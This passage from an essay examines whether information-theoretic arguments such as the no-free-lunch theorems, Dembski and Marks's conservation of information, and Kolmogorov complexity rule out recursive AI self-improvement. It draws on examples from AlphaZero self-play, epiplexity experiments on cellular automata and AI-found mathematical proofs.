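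None of this makes Wolpert a sceptic about learning. The uniform average is a tool for comparing algorithms, and in Wolpert's words the theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating it. An algorithm's actual performance is its score on each function, weighted by the probability P(f) of meeting that function:

Σ P(f) × (the algorithm's score on f).

How well an algorithm performs depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on. Wolpert supposes that thousands of person-years of research on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) have produced algorithms that suit the versions researchers care about.

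Wolpert is right that mathematics alone cannot show that the world is orderly, but a critic of the intelligence explosion must also assume that it is. Chollet argues from the record of billions of human brains, none of which designed a greater intelligence. If every possible universe were equally likely, that record would be no evidence about the next attempt. A critic who treats it as evidence has accepted that the past is a guide to the future, and in that case an AI can learn from the past too.

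### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute over general intelligence resurfaced in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, made the remark on a podcast. He said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which people are terrible at because they lack the memory to explore the possible moves as a computer does.

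Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the no-free-lunch theorem's lesson that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in theory a general system of this kind could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

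LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem against any definition of artificial general intelligence that covers every computable task, and add that dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks leaves none for each one.

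They have a good case against a machine that does everything well. But the theorem doesn't involve energy, so the argument about energy is separate, and it works only if each task needs its own share of energy. Many tasks have a lot in common. For example, a student who has learned algebra doesn't have to relearn it for every physics problem.

Goldfeder and colleagues also quote Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which he gave two years after the essay. It measures how efficiently a system acquires skills "over a scope of tasks", given what it already knew and how much experience it had. If the scope is narrower than all possible tasks, the no-free-lunch theorem generally allows one system to be more intelligent than another, and a successor to be more intelligent still.

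The paper's own proposal is even less of an obstacle to Good's argument. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace the goal of general intelligence with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, presumably including designing AI systems.

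## Does finding a better search method cost as much as it saves?

The no-free-lunch theorems compare search methods without considering where a method comes from. An AI that redesigns itself is searching for a better search method. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an engineer, argue that this search is at least as hard as the problems the new method is meant to help with. They call their result conservation of information, though it is a different theorem from Levin's. They directed the argument against the theory of evolution, but if it worked there, it would also count against recursive self-improvement.

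### Measuring a method in bits

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, start from blind search, which tries possibilities at random. If blind search succeeds with probability p, the difficulty of the problem is −log₂ p bits. A method that uses knowledge about the problem succeeds with probability q, which leaves a difficulty of −log₂ q bits. The difference is the method's active information,

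log₂(q/p).

Suppose p is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and q is ½. The difficulty falls from 20 bits to 1 bit, so the active information is 19 bits.

Their example is a lock with five wheels of ten digits each and eight attempts to open it. Blind guessing has an 8 in 100,000 chance of success. Someone who knows that all the digits are even has only 3,125 combinations to choose from, so their chance is 8 in 3,125. That is 32 times better, so the knowledge is worth five bits. False knowledge has a negative value. If the digits are all odd, someone who tries only even ones will never open the lock.

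Extra attempts also add bits, but slowly. As long as success remains unlikely, Q blind attempts provide about log₂ Q bits, so doubling the number of attempts adds only one bit. Getting 19 bits takes roughly half a million attempts, and getting 100 takes about 10³⁰. Brute force is hopeless for large problems, so it matters where good methods come from.

### Choosing a method blindly

Suppose someone picks a method at random from a collection whose average success rate is p, the same as blind search. Let f be the fraction of these methods that succeed with a probability of at least q. They alone contribute at least f × q to the average, so f × q ≤ p, and therefore

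f ≤ p/q.

In the example, p/q is 2⁻¹⁹, so at most one method in 524,288 is good enough. Finding one by blind choice is a problem of at least 19 bits, which cancels the 19 bits the method saves. The reasoning is sound, and the same reasoning shows that no more than a tenth of a town can earn ten times the town's average income.

Dembski sometimes claims more than this. *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (Evolution News and Views, 2012) describes a search for the number 6 among the numbers 1 to 6. Rolling a die succeeds one time in six. The searcher can instead pick one of six machines, each of which delivers a different number half the time and each of the other five numbers a tenth of the time. Dembski multiplies the 1/6 chance of picking the right machine by its success rate of 1/2, gets 1/12, and concludes that the searcher is worse off than with the die. But the other five machines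 also deliver a 6 a tenth of the time, which adds 5/6 × 1/10, or another 1/12. The total chance of success is 1/6, the same as with the die.

An earlier paper, Dembski and Marks's *The Search for a Search* (2010), makes a similar slip. It proves that the average active information of an uninformed method is never positive, and infers that any arbitrary assumption makes a search perform worse than blind search on average. *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012) calls this surprising, since the no-free-lunch theorems suggest that performance should be equal. The success rates are in fact equal. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a searcher opens the left one three times in four. The searcher finds the prize half the time, as a blind searcher would. The active information is 0.58 bits if the prize is on the left and −1 bit if it is on the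 right, which averages −0.21. The average is negative because halving the success rate lowers its logarithm more than a 50% gain raises it.

The information needed to find a better method also depends heavily on how one spreads probability over methods. Suppose a target is hidden in one of 2²⁰ places, and each available method favours one place, where it looks half the time. Only one method favours the right place, so choosing it blindly takes 20 bits. Dembski and Marks instead treat every possible way of distributing probability over the places as equally likely. Nearly all of these spread the probability very thinly, and by their formula, reaching a success rate of ½ takes 1,048,575 bits, even though the target and the improvement are the same.

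### A regress to the Big Bang

A programmer who has narrowed the choice to two methods, one of which works, needs only one more bit of information. Dembski and Marks would say that the narrowing required information too. Someone could search for a good way of choosing methods, or for a good way of finding such a way, but they prove that if the choice is uniform at every level, the final search still succeeds with probability p. Information added at any level affects the final search. Suppose the target is the bottom right square of a four-by-four grid. A searcher who tosses a coin to choose between the right-hand column and the bottom three rows, then picks a square there at random, succeeds one time in six instead of one in sixteen. If the target is at the bottom left, the same method lowers the chance to one in 24.

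Dembski uses this regress against evolution. Evolution finds working proteins far more often than blind search would, so on this view it must draw on information from somewhere. If the environment supplied it, the environment must have got it from an earlier state of the world, and so on back to the Big Bang, with the amount never shrinking. Dembski concludes that an intelligence put it there. This is a version of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of deliberate planning. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID ... or something else (part 2)* (2009) quotes Dembski as saying that the work points to sources beyond evolution "and thus, indirectly, to a designer". Dembski was still defending the principle in January 2026, on ID the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026).

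The corresponding argument about AI would be that a self-improving program only uses up information its programmers gave it. Holloway came close to making this argument in *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*. When a forum member pointed out that organisms can learn about their environment, Holloway replied that a large amount of information in the environment would still need explaining, and cited Dembski's regress.

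But the regress is about where information first came from, and an AI can use the order in the world without explaining its origin. Dembski accepts that bacteria evolved an enzyme that digests nylon, and that engineers solve real problems with evolutionary algorithms. Someone could believe that a designer arranged the laws of nature and still expect an AI to learn from them, as scientists do. The argument would count against an intelligence explosion only if an AI could gain nothing from its surroundings beyond what its programmers had put into it.

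### Häggström's objection

The statistician Olle Häggström objected to an earlier step in the argument. In the 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, Dembski had argued that blind search could never find the DNA of a complex animal, and that by the no-free-lunch theorem no other search could be expected to do better unless someone had fitted it to the problem. *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (Häggström, 2006) answers that the theorem assumes a world with no structure, where the value at one point gives no information about the values at other points. The theorem then amounts to observing that no strategy is best for finding the ace of spades in a well-shuffled, face-down deck.

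Similar DNA sequences tend to have similar fitness. If each sequence's fitness were independent of its neighbours', changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as writing a new genome at random, yet people are born with new mutations all the time and usually survive them. This similarity makes it worthwhile to keep a small improvement and look for another nearby. Häggström responds to the suggestion that such a convenient pattern needs a designer by arguing that similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature.

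Dembski and Marks responded, and Häggström replied in *Uniform distribution is a model assumption* (2007), whose title states its main point. Dembski and Marks justify the uniform distribution by Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which recommends treating possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about them. That may be good advice for a gambler who knows nothing, but it is not evidence that nature follows a uniform distribution. *Another smackdown of Dembski & Marks* (2009) quotes a similar criticism from another blog, that scientists judge a model's assumptions by how well the model predicts and describes, not by how far it departs from uniformity.

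The biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English accept the theorems but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. Their paper *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015) uses a simple model of evolution to criticise the search-for-a-search argument. According to their follow-up, *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), the model shows that once there are organisms that reproduce and differ in fitness, evolution finds higher fitness much more effectively than random guessing. Randy Isaac objects that when a computer model of a natural process needs intelligent input, it does so because people wrote the model, and that doesn't show the process itself needs any. His objection is less useful in a debate about AI, because people did write the first program.

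Dembski's usual reply to such critics is that a landscape smooth enough for evolution to climb would itself be a remarkable fact that needs explaining. That may be true, but to measure the information in bits, Dembski has to say how probable such a landscape was. That requires a probability distribution over possible worlds, and nobody has any evidence about that distribution.

Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, tries to avoid the difficulty by counting problems. For a fixed method and targets of a fixed size, at most a fraction p/q of all possible problems allow a success rate of q. Montañez says this answers critics of the uniform distribution because the count is the same whatever the real distribution is. But problems that are a small fraction of the possible ones can still come up often. Only a tiny fraction of all possible strings of letters are English sentences, yet most of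 what people write to each other in England is English. Montañez also says that a method gains on average only if the true distribution favours problems that suit it, and Häggström says the real world does favour such problems.

The same paper has a more useful result, about how much a search has to know. If all targets are equally likely, a search can have a success rate of q per attempt only if its sources of information, such as training data or measurements, share at least

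q × (−log₂ p) − 1

bits of mutual information with the target. With p = 2⁻²⁰ and q = ½, that is nine bits. A search for something random does need information about it, then, but the information can come from a measurement as well as from a programmer.

### Reusing a method

The bound of p/q assumes that whoever picks the method does so blindly. AI developers choose methods by trying them on real problems and keeping the ones that work, and a self-improving AI could do the same.

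Testing search methods doesn't help much if there is only one problem and no sign of progress until it is solved. Dembski compares a good search method to a treasure map, and points out that for every map with the cross in the right place there are many with it in the wrong place. The only way to test such a map is to dig at the cross, so trying maps at random is no better than digging at random.

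Suppose there are 1,000 islands, each with 2²⁰ places to dig and one treasure, and that the pirates always buried it under one of the island's two palm trees. Blind digging takes about 524,000 holes per island on average, or 524 million in all. A searcher could instead dig blindly on three islands, notice that the treasure was under a palm every time, and start with the palms from then on. The first three islands take about 1.6 million holes and the other 997 take one or two each, so the total is about 0.3% of what blind digging would need. On each of the 997 islands, the first hole has a 50% chance of success instead of about one in a million, a gain of 19 bits per island from a method the searcher had to find only once.

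This is consistent with the theorem, because the saving comes from what the islands have in common. If the treasures were in unrelated places, the palm rule would be no better than any other on the fourth island, however well it had done on the first three. How much a self-improving AI saves therefore depends on how closely its future problems resemble the ones on which it tested its methods. Methods for writing software or training neural networks have carried over from one task to the next for decades, which is strong evidence that many real problems are alike in this way.

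A choice that takes many bits to specify can also take little time to make. A computer that can test 1,000 methods a second can make a 19-bit choice blindly in about nine minutes, by trying all 524,288 options. At 50 bits, the same procedure would take about 36,000 years. The critics are right that blind redesign soon becomes hopeless, but this is a reason to expect an AI to redesign itself using some knowledge of which changes are likely to help.

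The measure also leaves out gains in speed. If an AI rewrites its code to run a thousand times faster and makes the same guesses in the same order, each guess is as likely to succeed as before, so the active information per guess is unchanged. But the AI can now make a thousand times as many guesses in an hour. When success is rare, those extra guesses add about ten bits by Dembski and Marks's own formula for repeated attempts.

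### Free lunches in self-play

In self-play, some search methods are better than others even when every possible problem counts equally. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (Wolpert and Macready, 2005) considers players that practise against each other to produce a champion, which then meets an outside opponent. The champion's score is the worst payoff that the opponent could inflict on it.

In the smallest example, the champion has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and each combination gives the champion a score of either ½ or 1. That makes 16 possible games. Suppose training tries one reply to each move, and the champion scores ½ with the first move and 1 with the second. The first move then guarantees only ½. The second guarantees 1 in half of the games that fit these results and ½ in the other half, depending on the untried reply, so its guaranteed score averages ¾. Over all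 16 games, a player who always prefers the move that did better in training averages a guaranteed score of 11/16, and one who prefers the move that did worse averages 9/16.

The original theorem doesn't apply because it covers only scores that depend on the values found during the search. A champion's score also depends on replies that the search may never have tried. One bad reply is enough to rule out a move, so a sensible player stops testing a move once it has done worse than another move's known minimum. The no-free-lunch result still holds when there is no champion, which Wolpert and Macready say is typical of biology, where species evolve together without choosing a representative for a final match. The advantage doesn't require a perfect opponent, however. In the small example, the better choice keeps its advantage of ¼ even against an opponent that knows only a quarter of the payoffs.

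The advantage can be modest. In one case, each side has 100 options and the payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1. A player with no training can guarantee 0.0099 on average, and one that uses 100 practice games to try every reply to a single move can guarantee about 0.0135.

Ewert and Marks (2017), in *Conservation of Information in Coevolutionary Searches*, accept that the published free lunches are real but deny that they let a search do without prior knowledge. They treat a practice game as part of a test. In one of their examples, an insecticide passes only if it kills nine kinds of pest. A tester with eight formulas can stop testing each one at its first failure, so needs only 22 of the 72 possible trials. The free lunch is that some ways of ordering the trials are better than others. But a tester who learned a formula's results on all nine pests at once would do at least as well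 with the same number of tests, and the no-free-lunch theorem does apply to that tester. Q practice games therefore provide at most about log₂ Q bits, as in blind search.

This bound assumes that payoffs are random, so one formula's results can't be used to predict another's. In chess, a reply that refutes one move often refutes similar ones, so a player can apply what it learns about one move to others like it. Programs that taught themselves chess by self-play probably gained far more from such regularities than from Wolpert and Macready's free lunch. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) applies self-play to programs, called warriors, that a language model writes to fight each other. Each new warrior trains against all its predecessors. Over successive rounds, the warriors became more robust in general, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. If the payoffs had been random, practice against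 old opponents would not have prepared the warriors for new ones.

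## How can computation alone make a system more capable?

A program that practises against itself gets better by computing for longer, without receiving any new data. Mathematicians do something similar when they derive theorems from known axioms. Entropy, mutual information and Kolmogorov complexity barely reflect this kind of progress, because none of them accounts for how much computation an answer requires.

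Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nobody published a correct proof until Andrew Wiles did in 1995. Yet a proof adds almost nothing to the Kolmogorov complexity of the problem. A short program that checks every possible proof in order of length would eventually print one, so

K(proof) ≤ K(axioms and statement) + c.

By this measure, three and a half centuries of work produced next to nothing.

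Entropy also fails to measure what a system gains from computation. A mathematical truth, like the list of best moves in chess, is fixed and so has zero entropy. The data processing inequality therefore sets no limit on what an AI could prove from axioms it already has.

Mathematicians in 1990 were unsure whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true, and one could express their uncertainty as a probability. But the standard rules of probability require anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them, so Shannon's theory, which uses those rules, cannot represent this kind of uncertainty.

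Some mathematical questions do have high-entropy answers. Suppose someone picks two 1,000-digit primes at random and publishes only their product. The choice has more than 6,000 bits of entropy, and the product carries all of them, because no other pair of primes has that product. The data processing inequality therefore doesn't prevent a program from recovering both primes from the product, but no known method could do it on an ordinary computer before the Sun burns out.

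### One position among 1,024

Zenil and colleagues illustrate the gap between having information and being able to use it with a list of n entries. One entry is a 1, the rest are 0, and the 1 is equally likely to be anywhere. Let M be its position. The full list carries log₂ n bits about M, since anyone who reads all of it knows where the 1 is. A learner who has time to inspect only the first b entries gets, on average,

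log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

bits. If n is 1,024, the list carries ten bits. With 512 inspections, the learner finds the 1 half the time and gains all ten. The other half of the time, the learner has only ruled out half the positions, which is worth one bit. The average is 5.5 bits. A single inspection yields about 0.01 bits on average, and 768 inspections yield eight. The ceiling set by the data processing inequality stays at ten bits throughout.

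The numbers are the same for a learner who has already read everything and only has to think. This answers the possible objection that reading another entry is a way of collecting data, which everyone agrees can add information. Suppose M is the key to a cipher with 1,024 possible keys, and the learner has one message in both plain and encrypted form. If only one key turns the first into the second, and there is no quicker method than trying keys, 512 trials yield 5.5 bits on average without any new data.

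Zenil and colleagues call the part that a limited procedure can extract *accessible information*. Let D be the learner's data and B its background knowledge. For a computing budget b, consider every procedure A that the learner can afford and that gives the kind of answer the task calls for. The accessible information is the largest number of bits about M that any of these answers contains:

Acc(b) = max I(M; A(D, B)).

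(Strictly, it is the least upper bound, in case no single procedure reaches the maximum.) Since a bigger budget still allows everything that a smaller one did,

Acc(b) ≤ Acc(b + 1) ≤ I(M; D, B).

The last term is the ceiling for any budget. A critic might reply that a search with an ever-growing budget is still a single program, so Levin's theorem applies to the whole search. Zenil and colleagues agree, but point out that describing a search does not make its result available before someone runs the search.

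The definition has two weaknesses as a measure of progress. It still relies on mutual information, so a single settled truth such as Fermat's theorem counts for zero bits at every compute limit. It also assumes the best procedure within the limit, whether or not anyone has discovered it. If some short program factors large numbers quickly, the definition already counts the prime factors of a published product as accessible, although nobody can find them. Discovering the program would therefore not change the measure, yet much of a self-improving AI's work would be discovering better algorithms. Counting only the procedures that the system knows how to find could fix this, but identifying them would be a hard problem.

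### What a limited observer can learn

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much an observer with limited computation can learn from a data source. They call the measure epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity".

The definition starts with a time limit T. Consider every program P that can, within that limit, assign a probability to any dataset and also generate datasets with those probabilities. Such a program is a model of the data, and one can use it to compress them. A dataset to which the program gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so someone who sends a friend first the program and then the encoded data needs an average of

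|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

bits. Here |P| is the length of the program, X is the dataset, and E stands for the average over all the datasets that the source might produce. A more detailed program takes more bits to send but may compress the data better. Let P* be the program with the smallest total. Its length, |P*|, is the epiplexity. The rest of the total, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to an observer with that much time.

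A million tosses of a fair coin have almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program that treats all sequences as equally likely does as well as any other. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, adding a few bits to the program to record the bias shortens the encoded data from a million bits to about 470,000. A large collection of English text would justify a far longer program that included spelling, grammar and many facts.

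The time limit matters most for data that are simple to produce but hard to see through. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can reliably tell from coin tosses. Cryptography depends on such generators, and Finzi and colleagues assume that they exist. If the seed has k bits and the output has n, the output's Shannon entropy is at most k, because the seed determines everything else. But they prove that for any observer whose running time is at most polynomial (bounded by some fixed power of the length of the data), the time-bounded entropy is more than

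n − 2 − nε,

where ε is the very small advantage that a fast program might have in telling the output from coin tosses. Running the generator therefore raises the time-bounded entropy by at least n − k − nε, minus a constant. For a 256-bit seed and a million bits of output, that would be an increase from about 256 bits to nearly a million, though the theorem is strictly about what happens as seeds get longer.

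So a fixed computation can create a great deal of information, if "information" means whatever an observer with limited time cannot predict. But this doesn't help an AI become more capable. By the same theorem, the output's epiplexity is at most c + nε, which is close to nothing, because there is nothing to learn from a string that looks like coin tosses. Whether computation can create structure matters more for self-improvement.

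The proofs about structure are much weaker. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources of n bits of data have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. Even for a trillion bits, log₂ n is only about 40, and they call the guaranteed amount "very modest". Their proof doesn't identify such a source. It also uses data from a program with a secret key far longer than the structure they prove exists, so the theorem doesn't show that a short program can create a lot of structure. They think the length of a program probably sets no fixed limit on the epiplexity of the data it produces, but they have not proved it.

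### Eight bits of rule

The evidence that short programs can create structure comes from experiments with elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change together at every step. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule gives the next value for each, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules.

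Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict from a row of 64 cells what the row would be 48 steps later. They tried networks of many sizes, with up to nine layers, and estimated the epiplexity and time-bounded entropy of 100 million symbols of output.

| Rule | Behaviour | Learnable structure | Apparent randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
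| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Almost none | As high as possible |
| 54 | Moving patterns that interact | High | Medium |

The networks learned rule 15 almost immediately, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 with longer training. All three rules take the same number of bits to write down and the same number of steps to run, so neither a program's length nor its running time determines how much can be learned from its output.

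These measurements are rough. Finding the true P* would require searching through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate its length from the way a network learns. Their simpler method adds up how much worse the network's predictions were at each point in training than at the end. A network that never improves scores zero, one that learns everything immediately scores low, and one that keeps improving for a long time scores high. A more rigorous method counts the bits needed to guide a second network along the same path as the first. The simpler estimate is often several times larger, but the two usually rank datasets in a similar order. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for measuring how many bits of structure a dataset contains.

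Networks can also learn skills that played no part in producing their data. In an example that Finzi and colleagues borrow from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a mystery writer can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader predicting the name has to reason from the clues to the murderer. Finzi and colleagues tested this idea by hiding up to five cells of a 32-cell row and training networks to predict the row four steps later under rule 30. Applying the rule is enough to produce the data, but predicting them well also requires working out the hidden cells from the parts of the answer that have already appeared. The networks came close to the best possible predictions, and their epiplexity was higher when they had hidden cells to work out. The training they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, so skills of this kind can take a great deal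 of training to acquire.

A model trained on human writing may be able to do more than imitate the people who wrote it. For example, predicting the result of an experiment from the description that comes before it may require an ability that the person writing the report didn't need, because they already knew the result.

### Why more structure is not always better

Epiplexity does not measure ability, because a better model can contain less structure. In another experiment, networks had to predict the row that results from 64 steps of rule 54. Some predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out the row at every fourth step. With small computing budgets, the direct networks gave the better descriptions of the data, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. They were probably learning to recognise the patterns that travel along the row and what happens when these collide. Above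 a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself, which takes only a short program.

Structure also has to be relevant to the task to be useful. A network could learn a great deal about rule 54 without learning anything about medicine. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on a large collection of chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. Putting the position first produced more epiplexity, perhaps because reconstructing a game from its last position requires a better understanding of the board. After some further training, the networks trained on that format were clearly better than the others at judging which side had the better position, but no better at solving chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues state that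 high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

Some evidence suggests that such learning can carry over to other tasks. Finzi and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on cellular automata did best on later tasks when the rules were complex, like rule 54. But an AI trying to improve by generating its own data could not choose that data by epiplexity alone. It would also need to test whether what it learned was useful.

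### From the rules of Go to superhuman play

Board games provide such a test, because the rules determine who has won. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned from thousands of games between people. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and had only the rules. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that after three days of playing against itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. After 40 days it was also stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie. According to a summary of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017), the program needed about five million games to reach a superhuman level.

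Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then used a more general version, AlphaZero, for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess, AlphaZero trained for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself, and overtook the champion program Stockfish after four. Training was this fast because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were producing games at the same time. A single chip would have taken about five years. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. In a later 1,000-game match, it won 155 and lost six, according to The Next Web (2018).

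AlphaZero's network takes a position and gives a probability p(a) for each possible move a, along with an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At first these are worthless. Before each move, however, the program uses them to guide a search through 800 lines of play, spending more of its time on the moves that look promising. The search ends with a new set of probabilities, π(a), which are usually better than the network's own because they take account of what happens several moves later. When the game is over, the rules determine the actual result z, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce

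(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves the network's judgement of who is winning. The second brings its first impressions closer to the conclusions of the search. The next search then starts from better first impressions and reaches better conclusions, and the network learns from those in turn.

AlphaZero turned slow calculation into fast judgement. During play it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but it still won because it spent much less time on bad moves.

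Training can make a system much more capable while hardly changing its Kolmogorov complexity. Steven Byrnes made this point in reply to @atroyn's argument, by comparing AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games. The source code for the two differs only in about four characters that set the number of games, so they have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, which doesn't take running time into account. But the second is much better at Go for anyone who wants to play now, without waiting for 10²⁰ games to finish. At the rate AlphaZero played its chess training games, the wait would be more than two billion years.

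Finzi and colleagues make a similar comparison with chess. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes, and a perfect player that searches every line of play is also a short program, but AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters. They explain the difference by saying that computation produced the information in the network, which a player needs only if its time is limited. This is an interpretation, since they don't measure AlphaZero's epiplexity, but it fits the rule 54 result, where a larger compute budget made a simpler solution possible.

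Whether self-play is a closed loop depends on what counts as outside the system. AlphaZero's program contained the rules of chess from the start, and no further information about chess came in during training, so the bounds on Kolmogorov complexity apply to it. Zenil and colleagues say self-play is not a closed loop because the rules determine who wins, whatever the network predicts, but those rules were already part of the program. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play without violating the bounds, which refutes the claim that a system needs new information to become much more capable.

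This doesn't show that such a process can become an intelligence explosion. AlphaZero's improved play gave it better training games, but it never redesigned its learning method. Zenil and colleagues also point out that winning at chess is a bounded task with a fixed score. A system that was improving at everything might also have to improve how it judges success, which would make it harder to tell real progress from a growing tendency to agree with itself.

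### Old axioms, new proofs

Mathematics is much broader than chess, but it also has fixed rules, which a proof checker can apply. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, with speeds becoming infinite, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's article *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is roughly a century of work for a single agent. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can break down without an outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed their proof in *Unforced Euler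 singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

Later that month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, which combines two n-by-n grids of numbers into a third. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications. Decades of research had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2. The proof shows that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For 10,000-by-10,000 grids, this means about a billion operations instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

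In December, Anthropic posted a proof that settles the invariant subspace problem. The proof shows that at least one bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps no closed subspace into itself except zero and the whole space. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, reports that an AI model found such an operator and that a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers.

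The paper on invariant subspaces is five pages long, and mathematicians could in principle have written it decades ago, because the proof required no new observations or experiments. A short program that checks every possible proof would eventually have found one, but even at five pages there are far too many candidates for this to work in practice. The AI systems succeeded because they searched in a much better order. The critics' measure doesn't capture this improvement, since the Kolmogorov complexity of a proof doesn't depend on how someone finds it.

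AlphaZero started from the rules alone, but the models behind these systems had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal of mathematics. Their results therefore show what computation can add to axioms and existing knowledge together. It isn't always clear how much the existing knowledge contributed. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a valuable hint came from outside, and the agents' 88 hours of computation account for less of the result. Even so, a good hint also follows from the axioms, and someone had to do the thinking that produced it.

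Mathematical discoveries like the matrix multiplication result could also improve AI itself. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so a faster method would let the same chips train larger models. The method already found may not help, because earlier record-breaking methods saved time only on matrices far larger than anyone uses. Still, an AI could find a more practical one without learning anything new about the world.

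### Water, cells and weather

The breakdown of smooth flows is a fact about the Navier–Stokes equations. Real water consists of molecules and cannot reach infinite speed, so the equations must stop describing it accurately before the speed they predict becomes infinite. A proof can show what follows from a theory, but we need measurements to find out where the theory fails.

AlphaZero was given the complete rules of chess, so it could simulate any game without error. Biologists have no such rules for a liver cell. In principle they could start from the laws of physics, and Finzi and colleagues suggest that simulating those laws might provide a simple model of much natural data. But they expect such simulations to require more computation than any physically possible observer could perform. An AI that designs drugs therefore has to use approximations, and it needs experiments to find out where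 they are wrong. Better reasoning might greatly reduce the number of experiments, but the results from games and mathematics don't show by how much.

In some cases, even perfect knowledge of a system's laws would not be enough to predict its behaviour. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz system, three simple equations that behave chaotically, like a toy version of the weather. A small difference between two starting points grows by a factor of about 2.7 every Lyapunov time. After 30 Lyapunov times, it is about ten trillion times larger, so a forecaster would need to know the starting point to about 43 more bits of precision than the forecast itself requires. The model received starting points recorded to ten bits, and its predictions were hardly better than those of a model that never saw the starting point. It learned the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends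 its time, and roughly how likely the system is to be in each part. Computation can reveal this long-run pattern because it follows from the equations, but finding where the system is at a particular time requires a measurement.

AI research is closer to chess than to weather forecasting in this respect. The code, the dataset and the test questions determine how well a new learning algorithm will do, so a researcher can find out by running it. An AI could therefore test many ideas for a better successor without observing anything outside the computer. The successor would still lack any facts about the world that its data do not contain, and tests on existing data might not predict how well it copes with situations that nobody has recorded.

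## What happens when a model learns from its own output?

AlphaZero trained on its own games, but the rules of chess determined who won each one. Most writing has no rules that determine whether it is good. Suppose a language model writes a million pages, and its developers train a successor to imitate them without any information about which pages are good. This is close to the closed loop that the critics have in mind, and researchers have studied it mathematically and in experiments.

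Let Q be the probabilities that the first model gives to different texts, and R those that the successor gives. Training usually tries to minimise log-loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that a model gave to the text that actually appeared. If the texts come from Q, the successor's average loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖R).

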